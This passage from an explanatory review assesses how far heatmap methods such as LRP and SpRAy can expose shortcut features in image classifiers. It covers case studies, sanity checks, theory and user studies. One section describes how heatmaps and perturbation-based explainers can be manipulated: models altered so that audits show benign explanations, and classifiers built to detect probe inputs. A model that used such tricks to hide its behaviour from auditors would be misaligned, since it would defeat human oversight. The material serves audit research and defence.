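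There is only weak evidence that the repair made the classifier fairer to women who wear collars, which might have justified some loss of accuracy. The direction came only from photographs of men, and it also captured uncovered ears. In photographs of women, it sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace, and in one example the relevance of a woman's collar increased after the repair. The researchers reported changes by gender but not by whether the person wore a collar. The most useful figure would have been the error rate for women with collars before and after the repair.

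### Sugar beet leaves on a gel

The audit with the strongest intervention concerns Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) used 2,410 images of discs cut from leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient gel. Of these, 504 came from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants the researchers had infected. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

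The images came from a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can distinguish. A convolutional network trained on them reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The researchers found this suspicious because the task is difficult. A second network, using only red, green and blue values, reached 89%.

The team used a variant of SpRAy with Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of LRP. They used a Fourier transform to convert each heatmap into a set of wave patterns before computing the distances. The hyperspectral network had two prediction strategies, one for each class. It relied on large areas of the leaf when it classified a sample as healthy and on the gel when it classified a sample as diseased, even when the leaf had visible spots.

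Schramowski and colleagues had already seen these strategies in individual heatmaps before clustering the heatmaps, and they added the Fourier transform to separate the strategies better. The clusters showed how widely the network used each strategy, but a team that had not seen the strategies might have chosen different settings and found different groups.

The researchers checked the gel without heatmaps by measuring the light it reflected. The gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones, so the clue was present in the images. The difference could even be an effect of the infection, but the clue would be missing in a farmer's field, where plants do not grow on laboratory gel.

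A plant biologist then decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers outlined the leaf in every image and retrained the networks with a penalty for relying on anything outside it. The hyperspectral network's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, and its heatmaps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots. The penalty acted directly on the quantities Grad-CAM uses to compute heatmaps, and the researchers chose its strength by looking at the heatmaps, so the heatmaps improved partly because the networks were trained to improve them. No strength they tried made the colour network ignore the gel completely.

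To test the change independently, the researchers replaced the background of every test image with a uniform one.

| Background in the test images | Original network (%) | Corrected network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real gel | 99 | 95 |
| Average values of the background | 81 | 87 |
| Average values of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

This is good evidence that the original network relied on the gel and that the correction reduced this reliance. The original network still reached 81% when every image had the average gel values as its background, so it must also have used information from the leaf, although its heatmaps suggested otherwise. It fell to 50% with the other background, probably because that background was unusual as well as because it removed the gel clue. The corrected network also lost at least eight points, so the background still affected it to some extent.

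### Pretrained models that many classifiers share

Kauffmann and colleagues used extensions of LRP, without SpRAy, to look for faults that classifiers can inherit from pretrained models such as PubMedCLIP.

These models turn each image into a list of numbers, so there is no class score to explain. The researchers measured the similarity of two images by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products. A method called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. Using BiLRP, the team discovered that PubMedCLIP was matching COVID-19 scans by their printed text.

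This fits the high false-positive rate of the COVID-19 classifier that the team built on PubMedCLIP. The 40% rate on the newer scans is only 10 errors in 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. Ordinary LRP heatmaps suggested that the classifier used marks in the upper right corner of the older scans as evidence against COVID-19. The newer scans without the disease had different marks, which could explain the false positives. The researchers did not report erasing the marks to see whether the classifier's answers changed.

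The researchers built classifiers for eight ImageNet truck classes on three general-purpose models and compared them with a conventional network trained with labels. BiLRP showed that one of the models, CLIP, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so text in an image can help it make the match. The researchers then intervened by adding a similar logo to all 400 test pictures.

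| Model | Original pictures (%) | With the logo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Conventional network | 83.8 | 83.2 |

CLIP classified only 18 fewer pictures correctly with the logo, but 55.1% of its errors were "garbage truck", the expected wrong answer, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Anders and colleagues had found that a garbage-truck watermark barely affected their VGG-16 network, and the conventional network here was also almost unaffected. An artefact that is harmless in one model can therefore be a problem in another. Switching off the five groups of neurons in an early layer that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%, without retraining.

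The evidence from a similar test on 16 classes of fish is less clear. BiLRP showed that all three models focused on the people holding the fish. On pictures with people, weighted so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the class, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. But SimCLR's accuracy was about the same on pictures without people, at 78.4%, while Barlow Twins reached 81.1%. The drop on pictures with people is therefore more convincing for Barlow Twins.

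Kauffmann and colleagues also audited systems that inspect factory products for defects. One simple system compares each new photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of defect-free products. The researchers used LRP to measure how much coarse and fine patterns contributed to its decisions, and found that it relied partly on fine noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which removes such noise, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. As with skull-stripping, the way the images were prepared affected which features the system relied on.

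The researchers say their study is the first to show Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every anomaly detector it covered.

### Successes without blind tests

The main audits differ in what they can support, partly because only some of them clustered heatmaps.

| Images | Clustering of heatmaps | Check that did not rely on heatmaps |
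|---|---|---|
| 1,980 ordinary brain scans | SpRAy with LRP | Eight versions of the images and 759 new scans |
| 452 iron maps of the brain | SpRAy with LRP | None |
| Skin lesions and faces, repaired by Anders and colleagues | None reported | Changes to activations |
| 2,410 leaf samples | SpRAy variant with Grad-CAM | Replaced backgrounds and measurements of the gel |
| 3,132 chest X-rays | None, LRP only | Accuracy by source |
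| Trucks from ImageNet | None, LRP only | Added logo |

In the brain-scan and leaf studies, the researchers suspected a problem before they clustered any heatmaps. Skull-stripping was already a hypothesis in the brain-scan study, and the gel had already appeared in individual heatmaps in the leaf study. These studies show that SpRAy can help describe a known problem in realistic data, but they do not test whether it would have found the problem unaided. Delzer and Bender had trouble recovering small groups even when they knew what to look for.

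In a blind test, auditors would examine several classifiers, only some of which had a serious fault, and try to identify the faulty ones. The test would also show how often auditors see a fault in a sound classifier. Published audits can't show this rate, because researchers have little incentive to write about classifiers in which they found no fault.

Such a test would need agreement on what counts as a fault, and medical experts may disagree. Rulers tend to appear beside malignant lesions in ISIC 2019, perhaps because dermatologists measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler may therefore be evidence that a doctor was suspicious of the lesion. Pacemakers are also more common in X-rays of people with enlarged hearts, and are good evidence of heart disease. But a classifier that relied on rulers or pacemakers would do worst on patients whom no doctor had yet examined closely, who would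 benefit most from an automated diagnosis.

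## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect the model

If the heatmaps do not reflect what the classifier computes, the audit will mislead even if the auditor sorts the heatmaps well and names every feature correctly. Clustering cannot correct this because it uses only them.

Researchers usually can't check a heatmap against a correct answer, because no one knows which features an ordinary classifier uses. Instead, they test whether heatmaps behave as faithful ones should. For example, changing a network's weights should change its heatmaps, and erasing the most relevant pixels should change its output. Several of the best-known tests left out LRP or covered only some of its rules, so their results do not necessarily apply to SpRAy.

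### Replacing what the network learned with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks predicted those labels for more than 95% of the training images, which is possible only by memorising them. In both cases, a faithful heatmap should look very different from that of a properly trained network.

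The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this study's tests, though summaries sometimes make the failures sound more general than they were. The clear failures were guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, and a combination of it with Grad-CAM. However, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug that had made these methods' heatmaps look unchanged when the early layers were random.

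Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value) produced heatmaps of a bird that still showed its shape after several steps, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The scores' absolute values stayed correlated with the original ones, while the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The main experiments did not include LRP, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that its ε rule is equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases, so the mixed result is a warning about the basic and ε rules. Multiplying by the pixel's value makes the picture visible in the heatmap even if the gradient is pure noise. This is less of a problem for SpRAy than for a human reader when SpRAy sums signed scores over grid cells, as it did on PASCAL VOC, because random signs largely cancel within a cell.

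### Why some LRP rules lose the last layers

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP directly, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one example, they computed VGG-16's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, using the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions. The two heatmaps were practically identical. They then compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class on 200 ImageNet pictures, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

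This happens because LRP passes relevance through the network by multiplying one matrix per layer. Each matrix contains the shares of relevance passed down, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. Under the positive-only rule, no share is negative and each column adds up to 1, so every layer averages the patterns it receives, and averaging makes them more alike.

Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4, so the result is nearly the same whichever output the relevance came from.

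Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single pattern c:

Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ → c uᵀ, and therefore c uᵀ v = (uᵀv) · c

Here v is the relevance entering at the top. Since uᵀv is a single number, v can only change the heatmap's brightness or reverse its sign, and programs usually rescale the brightness. The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, and convolutional layers mix only nearby positions, so the researchers also measured the effect. They sent pairs of random relevance patterns down through each network and compared the results at the bottom. Most of the modified rules made the two patterns almost parallel, even in the six-layer network.

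Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron in the example instead passes on 150% and −50% of its relevance, relevance that starts on the left becomes 4.5 and −3.5 after three layers, and relevance that starts on the right becomes −3.5 and 4.5. The outputs are still easy to tell apart, but the scores have grown, and in a deep network this growth shows up as noise.

| LRP rule | Does information from later layers survive? | Use in the main SpRAy studies |
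|---|---|---|
| Basic | Yes | Linear part of the Fisher vector classifier |
| ε | It should, since it only adds a stabilising term to the basic rule | Fisher vectors, and layers near the output on ImageNet |
| αβ with α = 1, β = 0 | No, the loss is fastest here | None |
| αβ with α = 2, β = −1 | Mostly not | The neural network on PASCAL VOC |
| Basic near the output, αβ in convolutional layers | Partly in VGG-16, mostly not in ResNet-50 | None |
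| γ | Less as γ grows, because the rule approaches the positive-only one | Middle layers on ImageNet |

This criticism applies to the neural network's aeroplane heatmaps, but not to the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag, because those came from the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a deep network. The finding about padded borders still stands because Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding and the score changed. But the heatmaps for "aeroplane" might have looked much the same for "boat", and nobody would notice this while clustering one class at a time. An auditor can check by computing heatmaps of the same images for a different class and clustering those too. If the suspicious group reappears unchanged, it is weak evidence of how the network recognises the original class.

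Mixing rules helps somewhat. In VGG-16, combining basic and αβ rules let the upper layers brighten or dim whole areas of the heatmap, but the fine detail stayed fixed. That may be enough for SpRAy on a coarse grid, where it mainly matters whether relevance lies in the corner or the middle. Combining the rules did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, because its last step averages over all positions and its late layers cover nearly the whole image.

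*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why heatmaps from guided backpropagation, the positive-only rule and related methods look so convincing. A neuron's weights and the image can each be drawn as an arrow. ReLU switches off every neuron whose arrow points away from the image. If the remaining arrows point in random directions on the image's side, their sideways parts cancel when added, and the sum points along the image. Ordinary gradients disturb this sum by giving some arrows negative coefficients, which the modified rules filter out. For a random network with one large hidden layer, Zheng and colleagues prove that the heatmap approximates the image.

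They conclude that such a heatmap shows the input information that the network uses in its decision, and should not be read as a score for each pixel. This complicates SpRAy's main argument for clustering heatmaps, which is that photographs resemble each other in ways that don't matter to the classifier. If the heatmaps are partly copies of the photographs, they will share those resemblances. On PASCAL VOC, both the network's heatmaps and the photographs formed a single group for horses and several for aeroplanes. However, the heatmaps were not simple copies, since they highlighted the edges of the frame in the aeroplane pictures but not the tags in the horse pictures.

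### The dispute about randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), who included several of LRP's developers, defended LRP by criticising the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by how much the explanations change.

One problem with the test is that noisy heatmaps can score well. Low similarity counts as a good result, and two unrelated patterns of noise have a similarity close to zero, so a program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would score very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so gradient maps may do well on the test partly because of their noise.

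The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers cannot depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the heatmaps from before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another, and each is multiplied by a random weight drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. When the larger one contributes positively, the smaller one contributes at least as much only about 3% of the time. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34 and found that its 1,000 output scores were still correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap should therefore look fairly similar too.

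These are good reasons not to use the test to rank heatmap methods. They don't apply to the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, which leaves the network intact and changes only the class to be explained. They also don't affect the theorem about non-negative matrices, which concerns the LRP rule, not the test.

Some of the same researchers, with others, then tried to repair the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions. One reduces noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture, and randomises the network from the bottom up. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

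score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder here means entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. The researchers applied this version to ten attribution methods, including LRP with the ε and positive-only rules. The ranking changed a good deal from the original test, and guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient. No method was consistently best, and in some settings a heatmap of random numbers narrowly beat the ε rule.

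Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method passes if the test is treated as yes-or-no, because every heatmap changed to some degree, but that all the methods score poorly in absolute terms. The pass is weak evidence for the positive-only rule because its heatmaps depend heavily on the early layers. The new versions of the test randomise those layers too, so the heatmaps would change even if they contained no information from the later layers. The researchers also rated how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances. The original and repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

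Test results also depend on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with two objects in each picture, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because they highlighted the object that determined the label and their heatmaps looked different for an untrained network. When a picture contains just one object, heatmaps may highlight it whether or not the network is trained.

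LRP can pass the sanity checks if its heatmaps are changed afterwards. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this by comparing each pixel's scores for all the classes and setting the irrelevant scores to zero. Sixt and colleagues examined a similar idea, subtracting the heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. They found that this made the results more specific to the class, but the underlying loss of information remained.

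Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new kind of vision transformer progressively from its deepest layers to its shallowest and found little similarity between the heatmaps. It took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' criticism makes that interpretation too generous, because noise also produces low similarity. A heatmap that changes may therefore still be wrong, although one that doesn't change at all is a serious warning.

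### When someone wants the heatmap to mislead

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Dombrowski and colleagues showed that heatmaps are easy to fake. They imperceptibly adjusted the pixels of an ordinary picture until its heatmap resembled a target, which could come from a completely different picture, while keeping the network's output almost constant. The attack worked on LRP as well as other methods. They traced the weakness to the strong curvature of the function a network computes, which allows a tiny change in the input to sharply change the gradient's direction. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function made heatmaps harder to manipulate.

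An auditor can largely avoid this attack by collecting the images independently, but manipulation of the model is harder to avoid. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), Anders, who had led the ImageNet screening, and colleagues changed models so that the heatmaps showed what the manipulator wanted while the predictions on real data stayed practically the same. LRP was again among the affected methods.

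The trick uses redundancy in the data. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every real picture, and a model's output is x₁. A supplier can change the model to

output = x₁ + a · (x₂ − x₁)

Since x₂ − x₁ is zero in every real picture, no test on such pictures can reveal the change. But when both pixels equal 1, the basic LRP rule now gives x₁ a relevance of 1 − a and x₂ a relevance of a, so setting a = 1 moves all the relevance to x₂. Real images have thousands of pixels with strong regularities among them, so a manipulator can use many such differences.

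A company that sells a skin-cancer classifier and knows that it relies on rulers could alter the model so that every heatmap highlights the lesion. SpRAy would then find no group of heatmaps that highlight rulers, but the classifier would still miss cancers photographed without one. An auditor who computed the heatmaps independently would also be misled, because the altered weights would produce the same heatmaps. Relying on heatmaps from the company would be worse, since they might not come from the model at all. The auditor also has to confirm that the company uses the weights being audited.

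Interventions can also be fooled, though less easily. In 2020, Slack and colleagues (cited by Sixt and colleagues) built a biased classifier to evade LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by altering its inputs. Both methods failed to detect the bias because the classifier was built to detect altered inputs and process them differently. A supplier could try the same with pictures in which a ruler has been pasted in or painted out. Photographing the same lesions twice, with and without a real ruler, would be safer because both versions would be natural images.

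Anders and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps only the part of an explanation corresponding to changes found in real data. In the example, this would ignore differences between x₁ and x₂ and give them equal credit. Applying the defence to photographs requires a good model of what photographs look like, and errors in that model would still allow manipulation.

### What theory can guarantee

Users of LRP have often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a mathematical guarantee that its heatmaps reflect the model. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that it guarantees very little. In a ReLU network, the theory's straight-line approximation is exact only if the reference point and the input lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs over which the network is a single linear function.

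In a test on a small network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs, none of the four LRP rules tested always produced suitable reference points. For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the reference points had the same gradient as the input, which a point must have to be in the same region. One network is enough to refute a general claim, but the percentage could be quite different for trained image classifiers.

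They also prove that if the theory's reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input, whose noise it was supposed to avoid, and that if the points may move with the input, they can be chosen to justify any heatmap. Deriving a rule from the theory is therefore no evidence that the rule is faithful, though this doesn't make any particular LRP heatmap wrong.

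Bilodeau and colleagues proved a broader negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on some baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich family of functions, such a method can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

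For example, suppose two models each take a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 halfway along and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the feature scores to sum to the total change in output, so the feature scores 1 in both models, even though a small increase near the actual value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

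LRP does not generally meet the conditions. The positive-only rule, for example, is not linear. Suppose two models compute 3x₁ − x₂ and x₂, and both inputs equal 1. The rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second. A linear method would therefore give scores of 2 and 1 for the sum of the models, 3x₁, but the rule gives 3 and 0. The basic rule comes closer, because in a ReLU network without biases it is equivalent to gradient × input, which is linear, and its scores add up to the output. But doubling the input of such a network always doubles its output, so these networks lack much of the flexibility the theorem requires. If the network has biases, some relevance goes to them, and the pixel scores no longer add up to the output.

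The theorem does not cover LRP, so it is not evidence against the method, but no comparable theorem shows that LRP answers these questions correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model repeatedly to find out. For an auditor, this means carrying out an intervention.

### Erasing the relevant pixels

Pixel-flipping is the most common measure of a heatmap's faithfulness to the model. It erases an image's pixels from most to least relevant, according to the heatmap, and records the class score after each step. If erasing the top 5% of pixels lowers a "horse" score from 10 to 4 for one heatmap and from 10 to 8 for another, the first heatmap marks more of what the network used. Researchers usually summarize the scores as the area under their curve, where lower is better.

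LRP tends to do well in erasure tests. Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies and tested three kinds of convolutional network. Several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation also beat them, although it had most clearly failed the randomisation tests. Zheng and colleagues' explanation for both results is that a heatmap showing the information the network takes in will mark pixels whose removal makes classification worse, even if the heatmap contains little about which class those pixels support. For example, erasing a horse's whole outline lowers the "horse" score, but would probably lower the "dog" score too.

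Like other masking tests, pixel-flipping produces unnatural pictures. A black square that hides a feature also adds four sharp edges, which may lower the score too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists such unnatural changes among the hidden choices that researchers should report before anyone interprets an attribution. Blurring the region or filling it in from its surroundings looks more natural, but different fillings give different results. Binder and colleagues themselves say the test is imperfect.

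Another remedy is the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR). As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, researchers erase the most relevant pixels from all the training images and train new classifiers from scratch on what is left. If accuracy falls sharply, the heatmaps had found important pixels. The new classifiers are trained on images with erased patches, so the patches' unfamiliarity no longer matters.

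ROAR is the wrong test for an audit, though. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag and the heatmaps correctly mark the tag. Erasing the tag leaves the horses visible, so a new classifier can learn to recognise them instead. Accuracy hardly falls, and the correct heatmaps get a bad score. ROAR measures whether the data contain other evidence for the class, which they nearly always do for a Clever Hans classifier. It also doesn't detect when heatmaps fail to reflect the network's later layers. Sixt and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly in ROAR's original results, both worse than random heatmaps.

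In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025) helped explain why such measures disagree. They put the heatmaps for all of a network's outputs side by side in a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how strongly the matrix stretches different patterns. This analysis is unrelated to SpRAy's clustering. If the largest value is small, the heatmaps are stable, meaning free of wild noise. If only one value is well above zero, all the heatmaps are versions of the same picture, which is the problem Sixt and colleagues had found.

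With LRP's γ rule, a user can trade one fault for the other. The total size of the scores, ignoring signs, can grow in each layer by a factor of at most

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active neuron. If c is 0.9, the limit is 19 for γ = 0 and 5.5 for γ = 0.3, and the factors multiply over the layers. Raising γ therefore suppresses noise, but it also makes heatmaps for different classes more alike.

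On VGG-16, Maess and colleagues found the best balance at γ = 0.04. At γ = 0.3, the heatmaps looked clean but did not distinguish well between classes. Yet γ = 0.3 scored best on a measure of entropy and on pixel-flipping, which erased up to 5% of each of 100 ImageNet pictures. On handwritten digits, the best settings on the three measures were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.10. Someone who tunes LRP by pixel-flipping alone may therefore choose a setting that hides differences between classes.

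A method's average score over ordinary pictures is also a poor measure of how well it highlights rare artefacts, such as the grey frame around some of the mountain bike pictures in ImageNet. A method that never highlighted the frame could still have an excellent average score, yet it would fail on the images an auditor needs to find.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

Researchers can test heatmaps without erasing anything by building a task in which they know what the network should use. In 2022, Arras and colleagues published CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them. The program that draws the scenes also records which pixels belong to the object each question is about. Arras and colleagues found that the positive-only LRP rule highlighted the right object particularly well, and suggested that the loss of information from later layers might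 matter only in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer to the same question, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The heatmaps did not visibly change with the answer, but they did change when the researchers asked a different question about the same scene.

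The heatmaps showed which object the question was about, and would have passed any test of location, but they didn't show why the network gave its answer. The network combines the question with the image features before its later layers. The heatmaps reflect the part of the network that receives this information, but not the later layers that determine the answer. If someone retrained the last layers to output "cube" for every sphere, the heatmaps would look the same.

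Benchmarks of this kind also assume that an accurate network uses the right object. That is reasonable for CLEVR-XAI, where objects vary independently, but an audit is supposed to test that assumption. Tests with planted artefacts are closer to an audit's purpose. The 2026 watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues is the most troubling recent result for SpRAy, because LRP highlighted harmless watermarks too. LRP also did badly on known brain structures in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) and on several vision transformers in 2026 tests by Nishankar and colleagues. Good results on older convolutional networks are therefore a poor guide to how LRP performs on newer designs.

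### Errors that many heatmaps share

SpRAy uses hundreds of heatmaps at once, which partly protects it from random errors. Suppose each heatmap has 400 cells and noise adds an independent error of about 0.05 to each cell. The noise adds about 2 to the squared distance between any two heatmaps, and this amount varies little from pair to pair because it is a sum over 400 cells. Two heatmaps with all their relevance on the same tag would have a squared distance of about 2 instead of 0, and two with relevance in different places would have about 4 instead of 2. Heatmaps that highlight the tag therefore keep the same nearest neighbours and still form a group. Averaging 100 heatmaps from that group cuts the noise to a tenth, so a reader can see the tag more clearly than in any single heatmap.

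The protection may fail when the tag attracts little of the relevance. If it attracts only a tenth, it changes the squared distance by a few hundredths at most, which is less than the variation in the noise. The heatmaps might then not form a group that can be averaged.

Analysing many heatmaps together does not average out a bias they share. If LRP highlights every conspicuous watermark, whether or not the network uses it, the heatmaps of all the watermarked pictures will have a bright patch in the same place. They become near neighbours, which widens the eigengap and raises the separability score τ. A larger sample makes this false group look more convincing, and changing the grid or the number of neighbours will probably not remove it, because the heatmaps themselves are wrong.

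An auditor can check for such a group by repeating the analysis with the same images and a different network, preferably one trained on data in which the watermark is equally common in every class. If the group appears again, the heatmaps alone are not a reason to suspect the original network of relying on the watermark. Comparing heatmaps from an unrelated attribution method is a weaker check, because Clark and colleagues' result held for more than one LRP rule, and methods that multiply by the pixel's value share some of the same faults.

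Shared bias can also hide a group. A rule that gives black pixels no relevance will miss a black border in every picture. A rule whose heatmaps don't depend on the later layers may produce the same heatmap for two strategies that differ only in those layers, such as treating a person in the picture as evidence for or against a boat. The two sets of pictures would then merge into one group. Comparing networks does not help, since the auditor has no suspicious group to compare. The only remedies are to use attribution methods with different weaknesses and to test likely artefacts directly, even when every heatmap looks sound.

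## Studies of people reading heatmaps

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if someone interprets it correctly. Most experiments on how well people interpret heatmaps use single heatmaps, often from methods other than LRP. They therefore only indirectly test the last step of SpRAy, in which a person inspects groups of heatmaps.

### Looking for an unknown artefact

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations reveal an artefact to someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. For the flawed versions, the training images of one class contained an artefact: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

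To check what each network had learned, the researchers added each artefact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the artefact's class, and sound if fewer than 10% did so for any of the three artefacts.

They then computed heatmaps by four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They did not include LRP. They compared heatmaps using a visual similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for hand X-rays.

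| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed network and an ideal heatmap that marks only the artefact | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Flawed and sound networks, on images with the artefact | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Flawed and sound networks, on images without the artefact | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |

The flawed networks' heatmaps marked the tag fairly well, and the results for stripes were similar. An auditor who suspected the tag could have used these heatmaps to confirm the suspicion. But there was a real risk of a false alarm, because the sound networks' heatmaps of tagged X-rays also resembled the ideal one, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with LRP and watermarks.

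The heatmaps were much worse at marking the blur than the tag. Even a heatmap that was bright across the whole background would not show whether the network responded to the blur or to the scenery. How much worse they were is uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix gives blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Clustering may help with diffuse artefacts, since SpRAy separated artificially brightened chest X-rays from ordinary ones. A person would still have to work out from the images that the group had brightness in common.

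The last row of the table represents an auditor who doesn't know about the artefact and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this auditor could not reliably detect the problem from the heatmaps. For three of the four methods the scores were below 0.4, so the flawed and sound networks' heatmaps looked different. But an auditor usually has no sound network for comparison, and the heatmaps of two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much.

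*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. The network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the heatmap could not highlight the patch because it was absent. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone checking a suspected artefact to use images that contain it and to explain the model's output for the class linked to it. SpRAy does both even if nobody suspects an artefact, provided the artefact occurs in the images it analyses.

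*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from flawed and sound models, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective for detecting unknown artefacts. However, a person would not necessarily notice a measurable difference between two sets of explanations.

### Would people recommend the flawed classifier?

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also tested 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible artefacts.

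Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies. Others saw a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
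|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The heatmaps evidently made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject a classifier that relied on an artefact. Adding a warning did not lower the median for heatmaps any further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results leaned towards rejection.

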